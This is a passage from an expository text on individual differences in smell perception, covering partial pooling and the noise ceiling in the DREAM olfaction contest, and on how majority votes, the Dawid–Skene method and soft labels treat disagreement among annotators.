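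The gap could also arise if the models in the individual contest had learned little about individuals. Consider a model that makes the same prediction for everyone, and so captures only what people share. Let ρ be the correlation between two people's ratings and n the number of people in the panel. From the formula for group averages in the section on culture, it follows that

correlation with one person's ratings = correlation with the panel's average × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

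Pleasantness ratings allow a rough check. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) analyzed 55 New Yorkers' pleasantness ratings of 421 of the molecules. Differences between molecules and between people's average ratings together made up 32 percent of the variance, so ρ is at most 0.32. With that value and 49 people, the square root is 0.58. A model that correlated with the panel's average at 0.71 would correlate with individuals at about 0.71 × 0.58 = 0.41, even if it used no information about them.

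That is also the best score in the individual contest. Such a close match is partly luck, since ρ may be somewhat lower than 0.32 and the 0.41 and 0.71 may come from different models. Still, the best score for individuals' pleasantness ratings is about what we would expect from a good model of the average person.

### What the winning team did

The method that won the individual contest is consistent with this. The winning team's paper, *Accurate prediction of personalized olfactory perception*, describes training a separate model for each person and attribute, or 49 × 21 = 1,029 models in all. Each was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees (here 100). A decision tree sorts molecules into groups using a series of questions about their features, such as whether they contain sulfur. Its prediction for a new molecule is the average rating of the training molecules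 in the same group. Each tree is built from a random sample of the molecules, and its questions are chosen from random sets of features, so the trees make different mistakes and averaging cancels some of them.

The team had reason to distrust individual ratings. One person spread intensity ratings evenly over the scale, another favored 100, and a third mostly stayed around 50. People also often rated a molecule as weaker at the higher concentration. *Accurate prediction of personalized olfactory perception from large-scale chemoinformatic features* gives the team's solution, which was to train each model on a mixture of the person's rating and the panel's average:

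training target = α × person's rating + (1 − α) × panel's average

With α = 1, a model learns only from its own person's ratings, while α = 0 gives everyone the same model, trained on the panel's average. The team chose α by cross-validation, repeatedly training models on four fifths of the training molecules and testing them on the rest. The best value was only 0.2, and α = 1 was the worst for the 19 descriptors. Because the panel's average includes the person, the actual weight on that person's rating was about 0.22.

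The team made two other changes unrelated to individuals. It used fragments of the molecules' names as extra features, since "acetic acid" shares letters with the names of related chemicals. It also added a second set of training examples using the average of each molecule's ratings at high and low concentration, which it describes as crucial for good performance.

### How much weight should one rating get?

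A model of one person learns mostly from other people's ratings because a single rating by that person is a noisy measurement of what they smell. The panel's average is less noisy, but it measures something slightly different. Partial pooling averages the two, weighting each by its reliability.

Suppose we know a molecule's average rating, and one person has rated it once. That person's true response differs from the average by a personal effect p, which has variance P across people. The rating also contains noise e, which has variance N. If we put weight w on the rating and 1 − w on the average, our estimate differs from the average by w(p + e), whereas the true response differs from it by p. The error is therefore

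w(p + e) − p = we − (1 − w)p

If the noise and the personal effect are independent and average zero, the expected squared error is

w²N + (1 − w)²P

A larger w lets in more noise, and a smaller w ignores more of the personal effect. The sum is smallest where its derivative, 2wN − 2(1 − w)P, is zero. Solving for w gives

best weight = P/(P + N)

If P is 1 and N is 4, the best weight on the person's rating is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. When the panel's average is 40 and the person answers 80, the best estimate is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 40 = 48. The expected squared error is 0.8, compared with 1 when using only the panel's average and 4 when using only the person's rating.

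If the person rates the molecule k times with independent noise each time, averaging the ratings reduces the noise variance to N/k. The best weight then becomes P/(P + N/k), which approaches 1 as k grows.

| Ratings by this person | Best weight on their average | Squared error with that weight | Squared error using only this person's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
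| 16 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

The 0.2 in this example matches the winning team's weight only because I chose the variances to make the arithmetic simple.

The team chose 0.2 because it gave the best correlations of the several values they tried, so it is not an estimate of P/(P + N). They also used the same weight for all 49 people and 21 attributes, and had to predict ratings for molecules that the person hadn't rated yet. A forest already removes some noise by averaging over similar molecules, which favors a higher weight. But personal effects that don't follow from a molecule's features don't help predict ratings for new molecules, which favors a lower weight.

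Repeated ratings give a direct estimate of the best weight for a single rating. As with Ada and Ben in the first section, the leftovers from two sniffs share only the personal effect, so they correlate at P/(P + N), which equals that weight. For pleasantness, Higashi found a correlation of 0.31 among the molecules that the New York panel rated twice. The best weight is therefore about 0.3 for one pleasantness rating and about 0.64 for the average of four. The German retest gave higher correlations for single odorants, partly because those correlations include response style.

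Higashi's analysis of a different task illustrates partial pooling. In it, 1,682 people had arranged faces on a screen by how similar the faces' personalities seemed. A person's later arrangements correlated at 0.314 with their own earlier ones, at 0.295 with the average of other people's arrangements, and at 0.351 with a blend of the two. But for pairs of faces the person had not arranged before, the blend was no better than the average of other people's arrangements, so partial pooling alone can't extend a person's tastes to new items.

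A single weight also works poorly for some molecules. Personal differences are unusually large for androstenone, because of the receptor OR7D4, so a person's own rating of it should get more weight. When a panel splits, as it does over whether cyclopentanethiol smells of garlic, pulling every prediction toward the average moves many of them toward an answer that hardly anyone gave.

### A ceiling that was too low

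Keller and colleagues conclude that their models came close to the theoretical limit of accuracy. They took that limit to be the test-retest correlation, reasoning that no model could predict a person's rating of a molecule better than the same person's second rating does. But a model could exceed that correlation, because the second rating contains noise that a model's prediction need not have.

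Let T be the variance of a person's true responses across molecules and N the noise variance of one rating. As in the section on datasets,

test-retest correlation = T/(T + N)

A perfect model predicts the true response itself. Its predictions have variance T, and their covariance with the ratings is also T. Therefore

correlation of a perfect model with one rating = T/√(T(T + N)) = √(T/(T + N))

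The noise ceiling is the square root of the test-retest correlation. If people's first and second ratings correlate at 0.36, a perfect model can reach a correlation of at most 0.60.

Brain-imaging researchers face the same problem when they predict noisy scans. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* defines the noise ceiling as the expected performance of the model that generated the responses. *A task-general connectivity model reveals variation in convergence of cortical inputs* also allows for noise in the prediction, and sets the ceiling at the square root of the product of the prediction's reliability and the data's reliability. When the prediction is a second rating, both reliabilities are 0.36, so the ceiling is √(0.36 × 0.36) = 0.36. The contest paper's limit is therefore correct for a second sniff but too low for a model.

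In practice, models do exceed a ceiling calculated without the square root. In *Predicting brain activation maps for arbitrary tasks with cognitive encoding models*, the models' average correlation was 0.71. The average ceiling was 0.80 with the square root and would have been about 0.66 without it. In Higashi's face data, a model that combined a person's earlier arrangements with what it had learned from other people reached 0.338, compared with 0.314 for the earlier arrangements alone.

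The correction greatly weakens the claim of near-optimal performance. Keller and colleagues plotted the model's correlation for each attribute against the test-retest correlation and fitted a line with a slope of 0.80. They expected a perfect model to have a slope of 1. If the line passes through zero, the model reached about 80 percent of the test-retest correlation. The table shows what that means for three possible values.

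| Test-retest correlation | Model's correlation (80 percent of it) | Perfect model's correlation | Model as a share of perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 32% |
| 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 48% |
| 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 64% |

Keller and colleagues add that for every attribute except "burnt", they could not statistically distinguish the model's correlation from the test-retest correlation. But only 20 molecules had repeat ratings, so the test could have missed large differences. Those molecules also came from the training set, and the paper's main text doesn't specify whether the model was trained without them before predicting their ratings. If it was trained on them, its scores would be too high. Keller and colleagues acknowledge that the individual predictions have much room for improvement.

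Higashi's figures suggest where predictions of pleasantness could improve. Molecules account for at most 32 percent of the variance, and lasting personal effects account for about 31 percent of the remaining 68 percent, or 21 percent of the total. A perfect model of the average person would therefore correlate with individuals' ratings at up to √0.32 = 0.57, and a perfect model of each person at up to √0.53 = 0.73. The best correlation in the contest was 0.41. Better predictions from molecules could close about half of the gap between 0.41 and 0.73, but closing the rest requires information about the person.

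Jesgarzewsky, Bierling and Croy (2026) make a similar mistake in *Decoding odor responses*. They write that a test-retest correlation of 0.7 limits a model to explaining 49 percent of the variance. They squared the 0.7, but a test-retest correlation is already a share of variance. The limit is 70 percent, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.84. Their model explained 51 percent of the variance in one measure on trials it had not trained on, slightly more than the limit they gave.

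### Individual prediction since 2024

Since 2024, researchers have published little on predicting individuals' smell ratings. No published model appears to use a person's receptor genes to predict how a new molecule will smell to them.

Higashi tested the contest's question most closely, using the New York pleasantness ratings. The model describes each molecule with eight numbers, based partly on its chemical features, and each person with four numbers, estimated from some of that person's ratings. The person's numbers determine how strongly each of the molecule's numbers affects the prediction. Higashi tested the model on people it had not trained on and compared it with a version that treats everyone alike. With 100 ratings per person, the personal version's correlation was 0.002 lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.006 to +0.003. In other settings, the personal version's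 correlation was at most 0.006 higher, which was not statistically significant.

The same change worked for ratings of artworks, where it raised the correlation from 0.43 to 0.55. The smell data came from only 55 people, and Higashi describes the chemical features as weak, so either could explain why it failed for smell. When the art data was cut to 129 people with 227 ratings each, the gain was still 0.09, but 129 is more than twice the number of people in the smell data.

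Smell may also be harder to personalize this way. The model relies on a general pattern in a person's ratings that carries over from some molecules to others. If much of the personal effect comes from single receptors that respond to few odorants, ratings of vanillin and cloves will be little help in predicting whether someone can smell androstenone. The correlation of 0.31 between repeated ratings shows that people do have lasting differences, despite the lack of a gain.

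Jesgarzewsky and colleagues instead predicted individual ratings from breathing, heart rate and facial muscle activity, recorded while people smelled six odorants. They analyzed data from 41 participants. On held-out trials, their models explained 45 to 51 percent of the variance in ratings of valence (roughly pleasantness), temperature and intensity. For intensity, most of the explained variance came from people's general rating level. Removing it reduced the explained variance by 35 percentage points, while removing each person's own pattern of bodily responses reduced it by only 3. The models also need recordings made while the person is smelling the odorant, and the test used the same six odorants as the training, so the results provide little evidence about new molecules.

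Other recent work either personalizes predictions from a different kind of input or leaves individual differences for later. *OlfactProfile* (2026) uses a profile of the person who supplied the odor labels, but predicts those labels from video and sound rather than from molecules. *Beyond Predictive Accuracy* (2026) examines how well chemical features predict ratings in both the New York data and the larger German dataset, but analyzes the German data by molecule rather than by person. *Decoding Mixture Perception through Computational Modeling of Component Interactions* (2026) models how the general population perceives mixtures, and lists genomic data and personal characteristics as future work.

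A partial pooling model could use genotype by starting from the average of people with the same receptor variants, instead of the whole panel's average, and then adjusting it using the person's own ratings. For guaiacol, variants of OR10G4 explain about 15 percent of the variance in perceived intensity, so a prediction based on them would correlate with the differences between people at roughly √0.15 = 0.39. Doing this for new molecules would require a dataset with many people, many molecules and everyone's receptor genes. Trimmer and colleagues had the genes of 332 people but only 68 stimuli. Keller and Vosshall tested 480 molecules on 55 people, which is far too few people to learn the effects of variants in some 400 receptor genes.

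## When is it right to merge labels into one?

Merging labels makes sense if every item has one true answer and the raters' errors are independent. It also makes sense if the goal is to describe a group as a whole, because the average is then the right answer even if people really differ. In other cases, merging can erase the answers of a consistent minority. Statistical methods that weight raters by their reliability don't prevent this, and they can make the merged label look almost certain.

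### When votes and averages work

Suppose each rater picks the correct label out of two 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority label is then correct 84 percent of the time with five raters and 98 percent with 25.

Majority voting works only if raters are right more often than wrong. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, as might happen with a trick question, the majority of 25 raters is right only about 15 percent of the time, and adding raters lowers that further.

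The mistakes must also be independent. If the errors of any two raters correlate at r, and one rater's error has variance V, then

variance of the average of n ratings = V × (r + (1 − r)/n)

When the correlation between raters' errors is r = 0.2, the typical error of their average never falls below √0.2, or about 45 percent, of a single rater's error, however many raters there are. When Lee and colleagues' panelists called a contaminated sample buttery, they all made the same mistake, so averaging didn't reduce the error.

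People sometimes want the average itself, as when a company sells one soap to everybody. An average is also a reasonable compromise when there is room for only one label. The mean is the number with the smallest total squared distance from everyone's ratings, and the most common label is the one the fewest raters dispute. But the raters have to resemble the population the label is supposed to describe.

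### The Dawid and Skene method

A majority vote counts careful and careless raters equally. Weighting raters by their accuracy would be better, but measuring accuracy seems to require the true answers, which are what the vote is supposed to find. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate both at once. Their example was patient records, where several doctors may record different answers for the same patient. The method has four steps:

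1. Guess the true label of each item from the votes. If three of five raters say "sweaty", the item has a 60 percent probability of being sweaty.
2. Treat these guesses as the truth, and calculate how common each true label is and how often each rater gives each answer when a particular label is true.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probabilities for every item, so that reliable raters count for more.
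4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes's rule. The probability that label k is true is proportional to the share of items with that label, multiplied by each rater's probability of giving their answer if k were true. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through a case in which two raters choose label 1 and a third chooses label 2.

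| | If label 1 is true | If label 2 is true |
|---|---|---|
| How common the label is | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Rater 1 answers "1" | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Rater 2 answers "1" | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Rater 3 answers "2" | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Product of the column | 0.00975 | 0.0768 |
| Probability | 11% | 89% |

The method chooses label 2, even though most raters chose label 1, because label 2 is more common and the third rater is more accurate. The method also ignores raters whose answers don't depend on the item. A rater who always picks the wrong one of two labels is as useful as one who is always right, because the method can reverse the answers. But if too many raters are always wrong, the method can't tell which answers are right.

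The Dawid and Skene method works well when each item has one correct label. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve raters, two of whom were wrong more often than right. With five labels per product, the method recovered 94.4 percent of the true labels, compared with 87.3 percent for majority vote. Without the two bad raters, its advantage shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points. In simulations for *STABLEVAL* (2026), the method still had the lowest error when up to 40 percent of raters were adversarial, while majority vote did much worse. Researchers also use the method to combine the verdicts of AI judges, and *AGORA* (2026) uses it as a baseline.

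### Six raters against four

Now suppose that ten people label 40 molecules as "sweaty" or "floral". They all agree about 20 of them. For each of the other 20, the same six people perceive one smell and the other four perceive the other, perhaps because the four have a different receptor variant. Nobody makes mistakes, and everyone would give the same answers tomorrow. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the six call ten molecules in each set sweaty and ten floral.

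In step 1, the method gives the majority's answer a probability of 60 percent for each disputed molecule. In step 2, it therefore estimates that each of the six labeled 20 + 0.6 × 20 = 32 of the 40 molecules correctly, or 80 percent, and that each of the four labeled 20 + 0.4 × 20 = 28 correctly, or 70 percent.

In step 3, the odds in favor of the majority's answer for a disputed molecule are

(0.8/0.2)⁶ × (0.3/0.7)⁴ = 4,096 × 0.034 = about 138 to 1

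One round raises the probability from 60 to 99.3 percent. In the next round, the method estimates that the six raters are 99.6 percent accurate and the four are 50.4 percent accurate, and further rounds bring these estimates to 100 and 50 percent. With two equally common labels, a coin flip would also be right 50 percent of the time, so the method gives the four raters' answers no weight, even though they are perfectly consistent.

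More data makes this worse. Analysts often add small imaginary counts to each rater's record so that no one gets a perfect score from only a few items. The table shows the result of adding one right and one wrong answer per rater for each true label, with half of the molecules still in dispute.

| Molecules labeled | Estimated accuracy of the six | Estimated accuracy of the four | Odds for the majority's answer on a disputed molecule |
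|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 50% | About 700 to 1 |
| 40 | 95% | 50% | About 86 million to 1 |
| 400 | 99.5% | 50% | About 66 trillion to 1 |

Asking everyone to smell the molecules again wouldn't help, because the method doesn't check whether each rater gives consistent answers. It would count the four raters' repeated answers as more mistakes. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) explains that models of this kind assume a single hidden label for each item, so they attribute disagreement to unreliable raters.

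The same thing happens with noisier raters. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated 150 raters, 80 percent in a majority group and 20 percent in a minority group, with five labels for each of 500 items. Up to a quarter of the answers were random on average. As the groups disagreed about more of the items, majority vote and the Dawid and Skene method still recovered the majority's true opinions but recovered fewer and fewer of the minority's.

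### Whom does the average describe?

*Accurate prediction of personalized olfactory perception from large-scale chemoinformatic features* reports that, of the 49 people in the DREAM odor prediction contest's dataset, 16 did not apply the word "garlic" to cyclopentanethiol, a molecule that contains sulfur, and 9 rated it 100 for garlic. If the 16 count as zeros and the other 24 people gave ratings between 1 and 99, the average must lie between 19 and 67. That average is at least 19 points too high for the 16 and at least 33 points too low for the 9, who together are about half of the panel. A yes-or-no vote would label the molecule "garlic", although a third of the panel did not use that word.

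The average describes the panel as a whole, so it is useful for comparing cyclopentanethiol with other molecules. It is much less useful for predicting what any one person will smell.

Some of the 16 may not have perceived anything unusual. The descriptor sliders started at 0, so some may have skipped the one for "garlic". Others may have smelled nothing, in which case the dataset leaves the descriptors blank. We can't tell from the counts alone how many of the 16 would leave out "garlic" again on a second sniff.

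An average can also combine different meanings of a word. About half the panel gave 2-acetylpyridine a 0 for "warm", while the other half perceived some warmth. The paper suggests that "warm" may be too ambiguous a word for smells.

### What majority labels hide

Researchers who work with text have argued about merging labels for at least a decade. In 2015, Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty questioned whether each item has a single truth, and proposed the Crowd Truth framework, which treats disagreement as a signal. In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), Barbara Plank introduced the term "human label variation" because "disagreement" and "noise" suggest that somebody is wrong. Plank argues that discarding this variation affects data, training and evaluation.

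In a 2019 study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, about 50 people judged whether one sentence followed from the other in nearly 500 pairs. Plank (2022) cited their finding in a keynote talk that the answers formed a second cluster for about 20 percent of the pairs. For the other 80 percent, one central answer with some scatter around it may be a fair description.

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined the disagreement that majority labels hide in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three people labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. Labelers disagreed about 48.7 percent of the posts in the training set and 950 posts in the test set. For 42.6 percent of those 950, they were split only between hate speech and offensive. Muhumuza and colleagues suggest that people have different thresholds for what counts as hate.

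They then trained three versions of BERT, an older and fairly small language model. The first learned from majority labels, and the second from soft labels, which give the share of raters who chose each answer. The third had a separate output for each of 106 raters and averaged these outputs to make a prediction. The last column of the table shows the average probability that each version assigned to its answer when it misclassified a post disputed between "hate speech" and "offensive".

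| Training labels | Accuracy when raters agreed | Accuracy when raters disagreed | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71% |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 65% |
| Each rater's own labels | 82.6% | 54.5% | 50% |

The results aren't enough to support Muhumuza and colleagues' conclusion that changes to training can't solve the problem and that researchers therefore need to change how they collect labels, for example by using a graduated scale of harm. Accuracy here means agreement with the majority label, so when three raters split two to one, a randomly chosen rater would score only 67 percent on average. Accuracy also counts only the model's top answer, so a model trained on soft labels could predict every split perfectly without scoring any higher for it. The third version also merges its raters again at the last step.

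The confidence figures are better evidence. The version trained on majority labels gave its wrong answers much higher confidence than the version trained on each rater's labels did. Someone who sees only the majority-label version's output would have little warning that people disagree about the post.

It is also unclear whether the raters had different thresholds. They disagreed about 68 percent of offensive posts, 51 percent of hateful ones and 36 percent of normal ones. But "offensive" lies between the other two labels, so careless slips in either direction would produce much the same pattern. For a better test, Muhumuza and colleagues compared the words that raters had highlighted to justify their labels. Among pairs of raters who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, 58 percent had in common more than half of the words that either had highlighted. Some pairs highlighted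 exactly the same words. This makes it unlikely that most of them had misread the post, although a rater can notice the right words and still choose a label carelessly. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three raters per post are too few to separate different thresholds from noise.

### How much disagreement is plain error?

One argument for merging labels is that people often disagree with themselves. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) asked people to label the same texts again and found that their answers were inconsistent about 25 percent of the time across four tasks. Noise alone would therefore make two people with identical views disagree about 25 percent of the time.

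Three such people would disagree up to 37 percent of the time. (On average, 0.75 of their three pairs would disagree, and a two-to-one split contains two disagreeing pairs.) If HateXplain's raters were equally inconsistent, noise alone could account for most of the 48.7 percent of posts they disagreed about. This comparison is rough because the 25 percent comes from other data, but it shows why a high rate of disagreement is weak evidence that people hold different views. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* also warns against circular reasoning, in which people infer from disagreement that a task is subjective and then use that subjectivity to explain the disagreement.

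Having people label the same items again can show how much of their disagreement lasts. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), people gave numerical judgments about ambiguous pictures, and some did so again five months later. Their answers correlated at 0.79 with their own earlier answers and at 0.67 with other people's. By the arithmetic used earlier for the New Yorkers' intensity ratings, the picture accounts for about 67 percent of the variation, lasting personal differences for 12 percent and noise for 21 percent. Merging these labels would therefore remove more noise than personal opinion, whereas the two were about equal in the New Yorkers' ratings. Few researchers who work with text collect the data for such a comparison, according to a review in an earlier version of Abercrombie and colleagues' *Consistency is Key* (2023).

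Asking someone to label the same item again can't detect a mistake they make every time, but asking for their reasons can help. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), the dataset of sentence pairs described in the first section, four annotators explained their labels and later judged all the explanations, including their own. A label counted as an error if everyone who had chosen it later rejected their own explanation.

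In one pair of sentences, the first says that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second says that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction because the text says 5 or 6 cents, but later rejected that reasoning because a minimum price doesn't rule out a higher one. Two of the other three annotators accepted the reasoning, so a vote among those three would have kept a label that the first annotator considered wrong.

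Annotators rejected 221 of their own 1,933 explanations, or about 11 percent. The 500 pairs had received 878 different labels, of which 129 were errors by this definition. Removing these still left an average of 1.5 acceptable labels per pair. Agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It reached 0.69 when the researchers kept only explanations that most of the other annotators accepted, but this increase is partly automatic, because removing unpopular answers also removes disagreement.

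Judging the explanations for labels also found more errors than counting votes. Weber-Genzel and colleagues used several methods to rank the labels from most to least suspicious, then counted the errors in each method's top 100. Ranking by votes from 100 crowd workers found 35 errors, while ranking by the other annotators' judgments of the explanations found 47. GPT-4, an AI model that also saw the explanations, found 46. Random guessing would find about 15.

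Many of the remaining differences seem to be between people who have each settled on one answer. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), people could choose several labels for a pair of sentences, but they chose only one 83 percent of the time. The researchers had planned to use 12 pairs that earlier annotators had labeled unanimously as a quality check, but the new answers varied even for such pairs.

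Chew and colleagues used the VariErr judgments to test whether a task has one shared truth or several. They modeled how likely one annotator was to accept another's explanation, and estimated how much this depended on the item, the explanation's author, the annotator judging it, and the pairing of the two. Pairings would matter a lot if six annotators consistently accepted each other's explanations and rejected those of the other four, while items would matter most if everyone found the same items difficult.

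Chew and colleagues conclude that VariErr fits individual truths better, but their estimates do not clearly support this. Their test for individual truths requires authors and pairings to matter much more than items, yet the variance was 0.94 for items, 0.23 for pairings and 0.02 for authors. The largest variance, 1.16, was for judges, which may only mean that some of the four judges were stricter than others. The pairings also include people judging their own explanations, so some of the 0.23 could come from a tendency to approve one's own work.

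### Merging within groups

If groups of raters hold different views, researchers can merge labels within each group instead of across all of them. Ivey and colleagues' NUTMEG method does this. It resembles the Dawid and Skene method, but it estimates a separate true label for each group and compares raters only with their own group's label. In the simulation with 150 raters, its estimates of each rater's reliability correlated at 0.81 with the correct values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar method that assumes one true label for everyone.

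NUTMEG requires each rater's group as input, and it assumes that each item has one true label for everyone in a group. It also needs enough labels from each group. When a minority made up 30 percent of the simulated raters, five labels per item were enough to recover its opinions with 92 percent accuracy, but when it made up 10 percent, even 15 were too few.

On real data, grouping people by gender, age, race or education helped a model predict how polite each group would find a text, but made no significant difference for offensiveness. Many people's views of what is offensive may not align with these groups, just as most differences in smell preferences are between people of the same culture.

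## What do soft labels preserve, and what do they lose?

A soft label records the share of raters who gave each answer, so a model can learn that people split six to four over a smell. It doesn't record who gave which answer, or whether each rater would answer the same way again. With few raters, the share is only a rough estimate.

### Training on shares

Suppose ten people smell a molecule and six of them say that "garlic" applies. A majority vote turns this into "garlic", while the soft label is 0.6 for "garlic" and 0.4 for "not garlic". The model also gives each answer a probability, and training reduces the cross-entropy between the two sets of numbers. If p is the share of raters who chose an answer and q is the model's probability for it, then

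loss = −Σ p log q

where the sum runs over the possible answers. If the model gives "garlic" a probability of q, the loss is −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q). Its slope, −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), is zero at q = 0.6, where the loss is smallest.

The same holds for any number of answers, because the loss is the sum of two parts:

−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q)

The first part is the entropy of the raters' answers, which is higher the more evenly they split and doesn't depend on the model. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the raters' shares. Since log x is never greater than x − 1, the KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities exactly match the shares.

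| Model's probability for "garlic" | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

With the majority label, the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more certain. Training on many similar molecules doesn't fully correct this. If 60 percent of people would call each molecule garlicky and 25 people rate each one, a majority vote labels about 85 percent of the molecules "garlic". A model that can't tell these molecules apart would learn to assign "garlic" a probability of 0.85 from the majority labels and 0.6 from the soft labels.

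Several odor words can apply to one molecule, so each word needs its own soft label for whether it applies. *Machine Learning Based Modelling of Human and Insect Olfaction* trains on the Dravnieks atlas's percentages of panelists who used each word, which are ready-made soft labels. According to *Hedonic Judgments of Chemical Compounds Are Correlated with Molecular Size*, the atlas's "percentage applicability" combines the share of about 120 panelists who used the word with their average score from 0 to 5. This isn't a soft label, because a middling value could come from many people who found the word slightly apt or from fewer who found it very apt.

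Much of the later work builds on *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019). The researchers collected 511,400 judgments of 10,000 small photographs, about 51 per image, in a dataset called CIFAR-10H. They trained eight image-recognition networks on either soft labels, which record the share of people who chose each category, or the standard single labels. Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5 to 84.5 percent on images similar to the training images and from 49.4 to 51.4 percent on very different ones. Networks trained on soft labels were also much less confident when they were wrong.

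### Do soft labels help?

In more recent tests, soft labels usually bring a model's probabilities closer to the share of raters who chose each label but have little effect on its accuracy. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on three datasets, ten times with each kind of label.

| Dataset | Raters per item | Accuracy with majority labels | Accuracy with soft labels | KL divergence with majority labels | KL divergence with soft labels |
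|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN (politeness of texts) | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| Images from CIFAR-10H, with more of the disputed ones | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

In Singh and colleagues' results, soft labels reduced the KL divergence by 32, 13 and 16 percent, an average of about 20 percent. They report the average as 32 percent, which is the figure for the images alone. The models' uncertainty also followed the raters' disagreement more closely. For ChaosNLI, the correlation between the entropy of the model's prediction and that of the raters' answers rose from 0.13 to 0.28, which is still low.

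Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives in Play*, found a similar pattern with two language models and four kinds of text judgment, including hate speech and irony. In all eight comparisons, soft labels brought the predictions closer to the raters' answers than majority labels did. Accuracy rose in five, fell in two and stayed the same in one.

Part of this gain might come from making the model less confident about everything, which doesn't require extra raters. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested this on ChaosNLI with label smoothing, which takes the same amount of probability from the majority label on every item and spreads it evenly over all the answers. Smoothing reduced the KL divergence from 0.226 to 0.175 at best, while soft labels reduced it to 0.136. But smoothing didn't help the model identify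 the items people disagreed about. The entropy correlation stayed between 0.45 and 0.49, about the same as with majority labels, whereas soft labels raised it to 0.64.

Collecting more votes can also correct wrong labels, which would improve a model even without training on the vote shares. To separate the two effects, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, 2026) had people relabel handwritten digits, then trained three small networks on either the new majority labels or the new soft labels. On digits that the raters disagreed about, networks trained on the better of two kinds of soft label were about 1 to 5 percentage points more accurate than those trained on the new majority labels. Corrected labels therefore can't explain the whole gain from soft labels.

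### Shares or single votes?

A model can also learn the shares without being given them. On each pass through the data, training can use one randomly chosen rater's answer as the label. If six of ten raters said "garlic", the label is "garlic" 60 percent of the time. If the model gives "garlic" a probability of q, the average loss is 0.6 × (−log q) + 0.4 × (−log(1 − q)), which equals the soft-label loss.

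Peterson and colleagues had already tried this, and *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) compared sampled labels with soft labels more carefully on the CIFAR-10H images. Each model's score was the cross-entropy between its predictions and the share of raters who chose each category, so lower is better. With all the votes available, training on sampled labels gave a score of 0.505 and training on soft labels gave 0.510, a difference that chance could easily explain. Training on majority labels gave 0.728. When each image was given another image's shares, accuracy fell to 12 percent, close to the 10 percent expected from guessing among the ten categories.

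The methods differed more when each image had only a few votes, which the researchers simulated by drawing votes from the full shares. With five votes, sampled labels scored 0.560 and soft labels 0.586. The researchers tried three versions of single-vote training with 5, 10, 25 and 50 votes, and all 12 comparisons favored single votes. But they ran each comparison only five times, and no individual difference was significant after correction for the number of tests. Both methods use the same votes, so any real advantage can't come from extra information. Perhaps labels that keep changing make it harder for the network to memorize an inaccurate share.

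### Contested and unanimous comments

An average improvement can also hide a loss on some items. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether the comments were sexist, and agreed unanimously on 66 percent. The researchers trained two language models on majority labels and on soft labels, and tested them on each dialect and on all three together.

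Soft labels brought the predictions closer to the votes on contested comments in seven of the eight comparisons, but moved them further from the votes on unanimous comments in six of the eight. The models still predicted the majority label about as well as before. Their average macro-F1 (an accuracy score that counts both answers equally) went from 0.765 to 0.774 on the combined test.

A model that can't tell which comments are contested should behave this way. Of the comments with a sexist majority, 57 percent had three votes out of three and 43 percent had two. Such a model minimizes the soft-label loss by predicting the average share, 0.86, for all of them. For the contested comments, this is closer than 1 to the true share of two thirds, but it is too low for the unanimous comments.

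The models had trouble telling contested comments from unanimous ones. When Bazaid and Zubiaga compared a contested comment with a unanimous one, the soft-label models' predictions were less certain for the contested one 60 to 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. GPT-5.6 Terra, a much larger model, did no better when the researchers asked it how many of the three raters had said yes.

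### How many raters does a share need?

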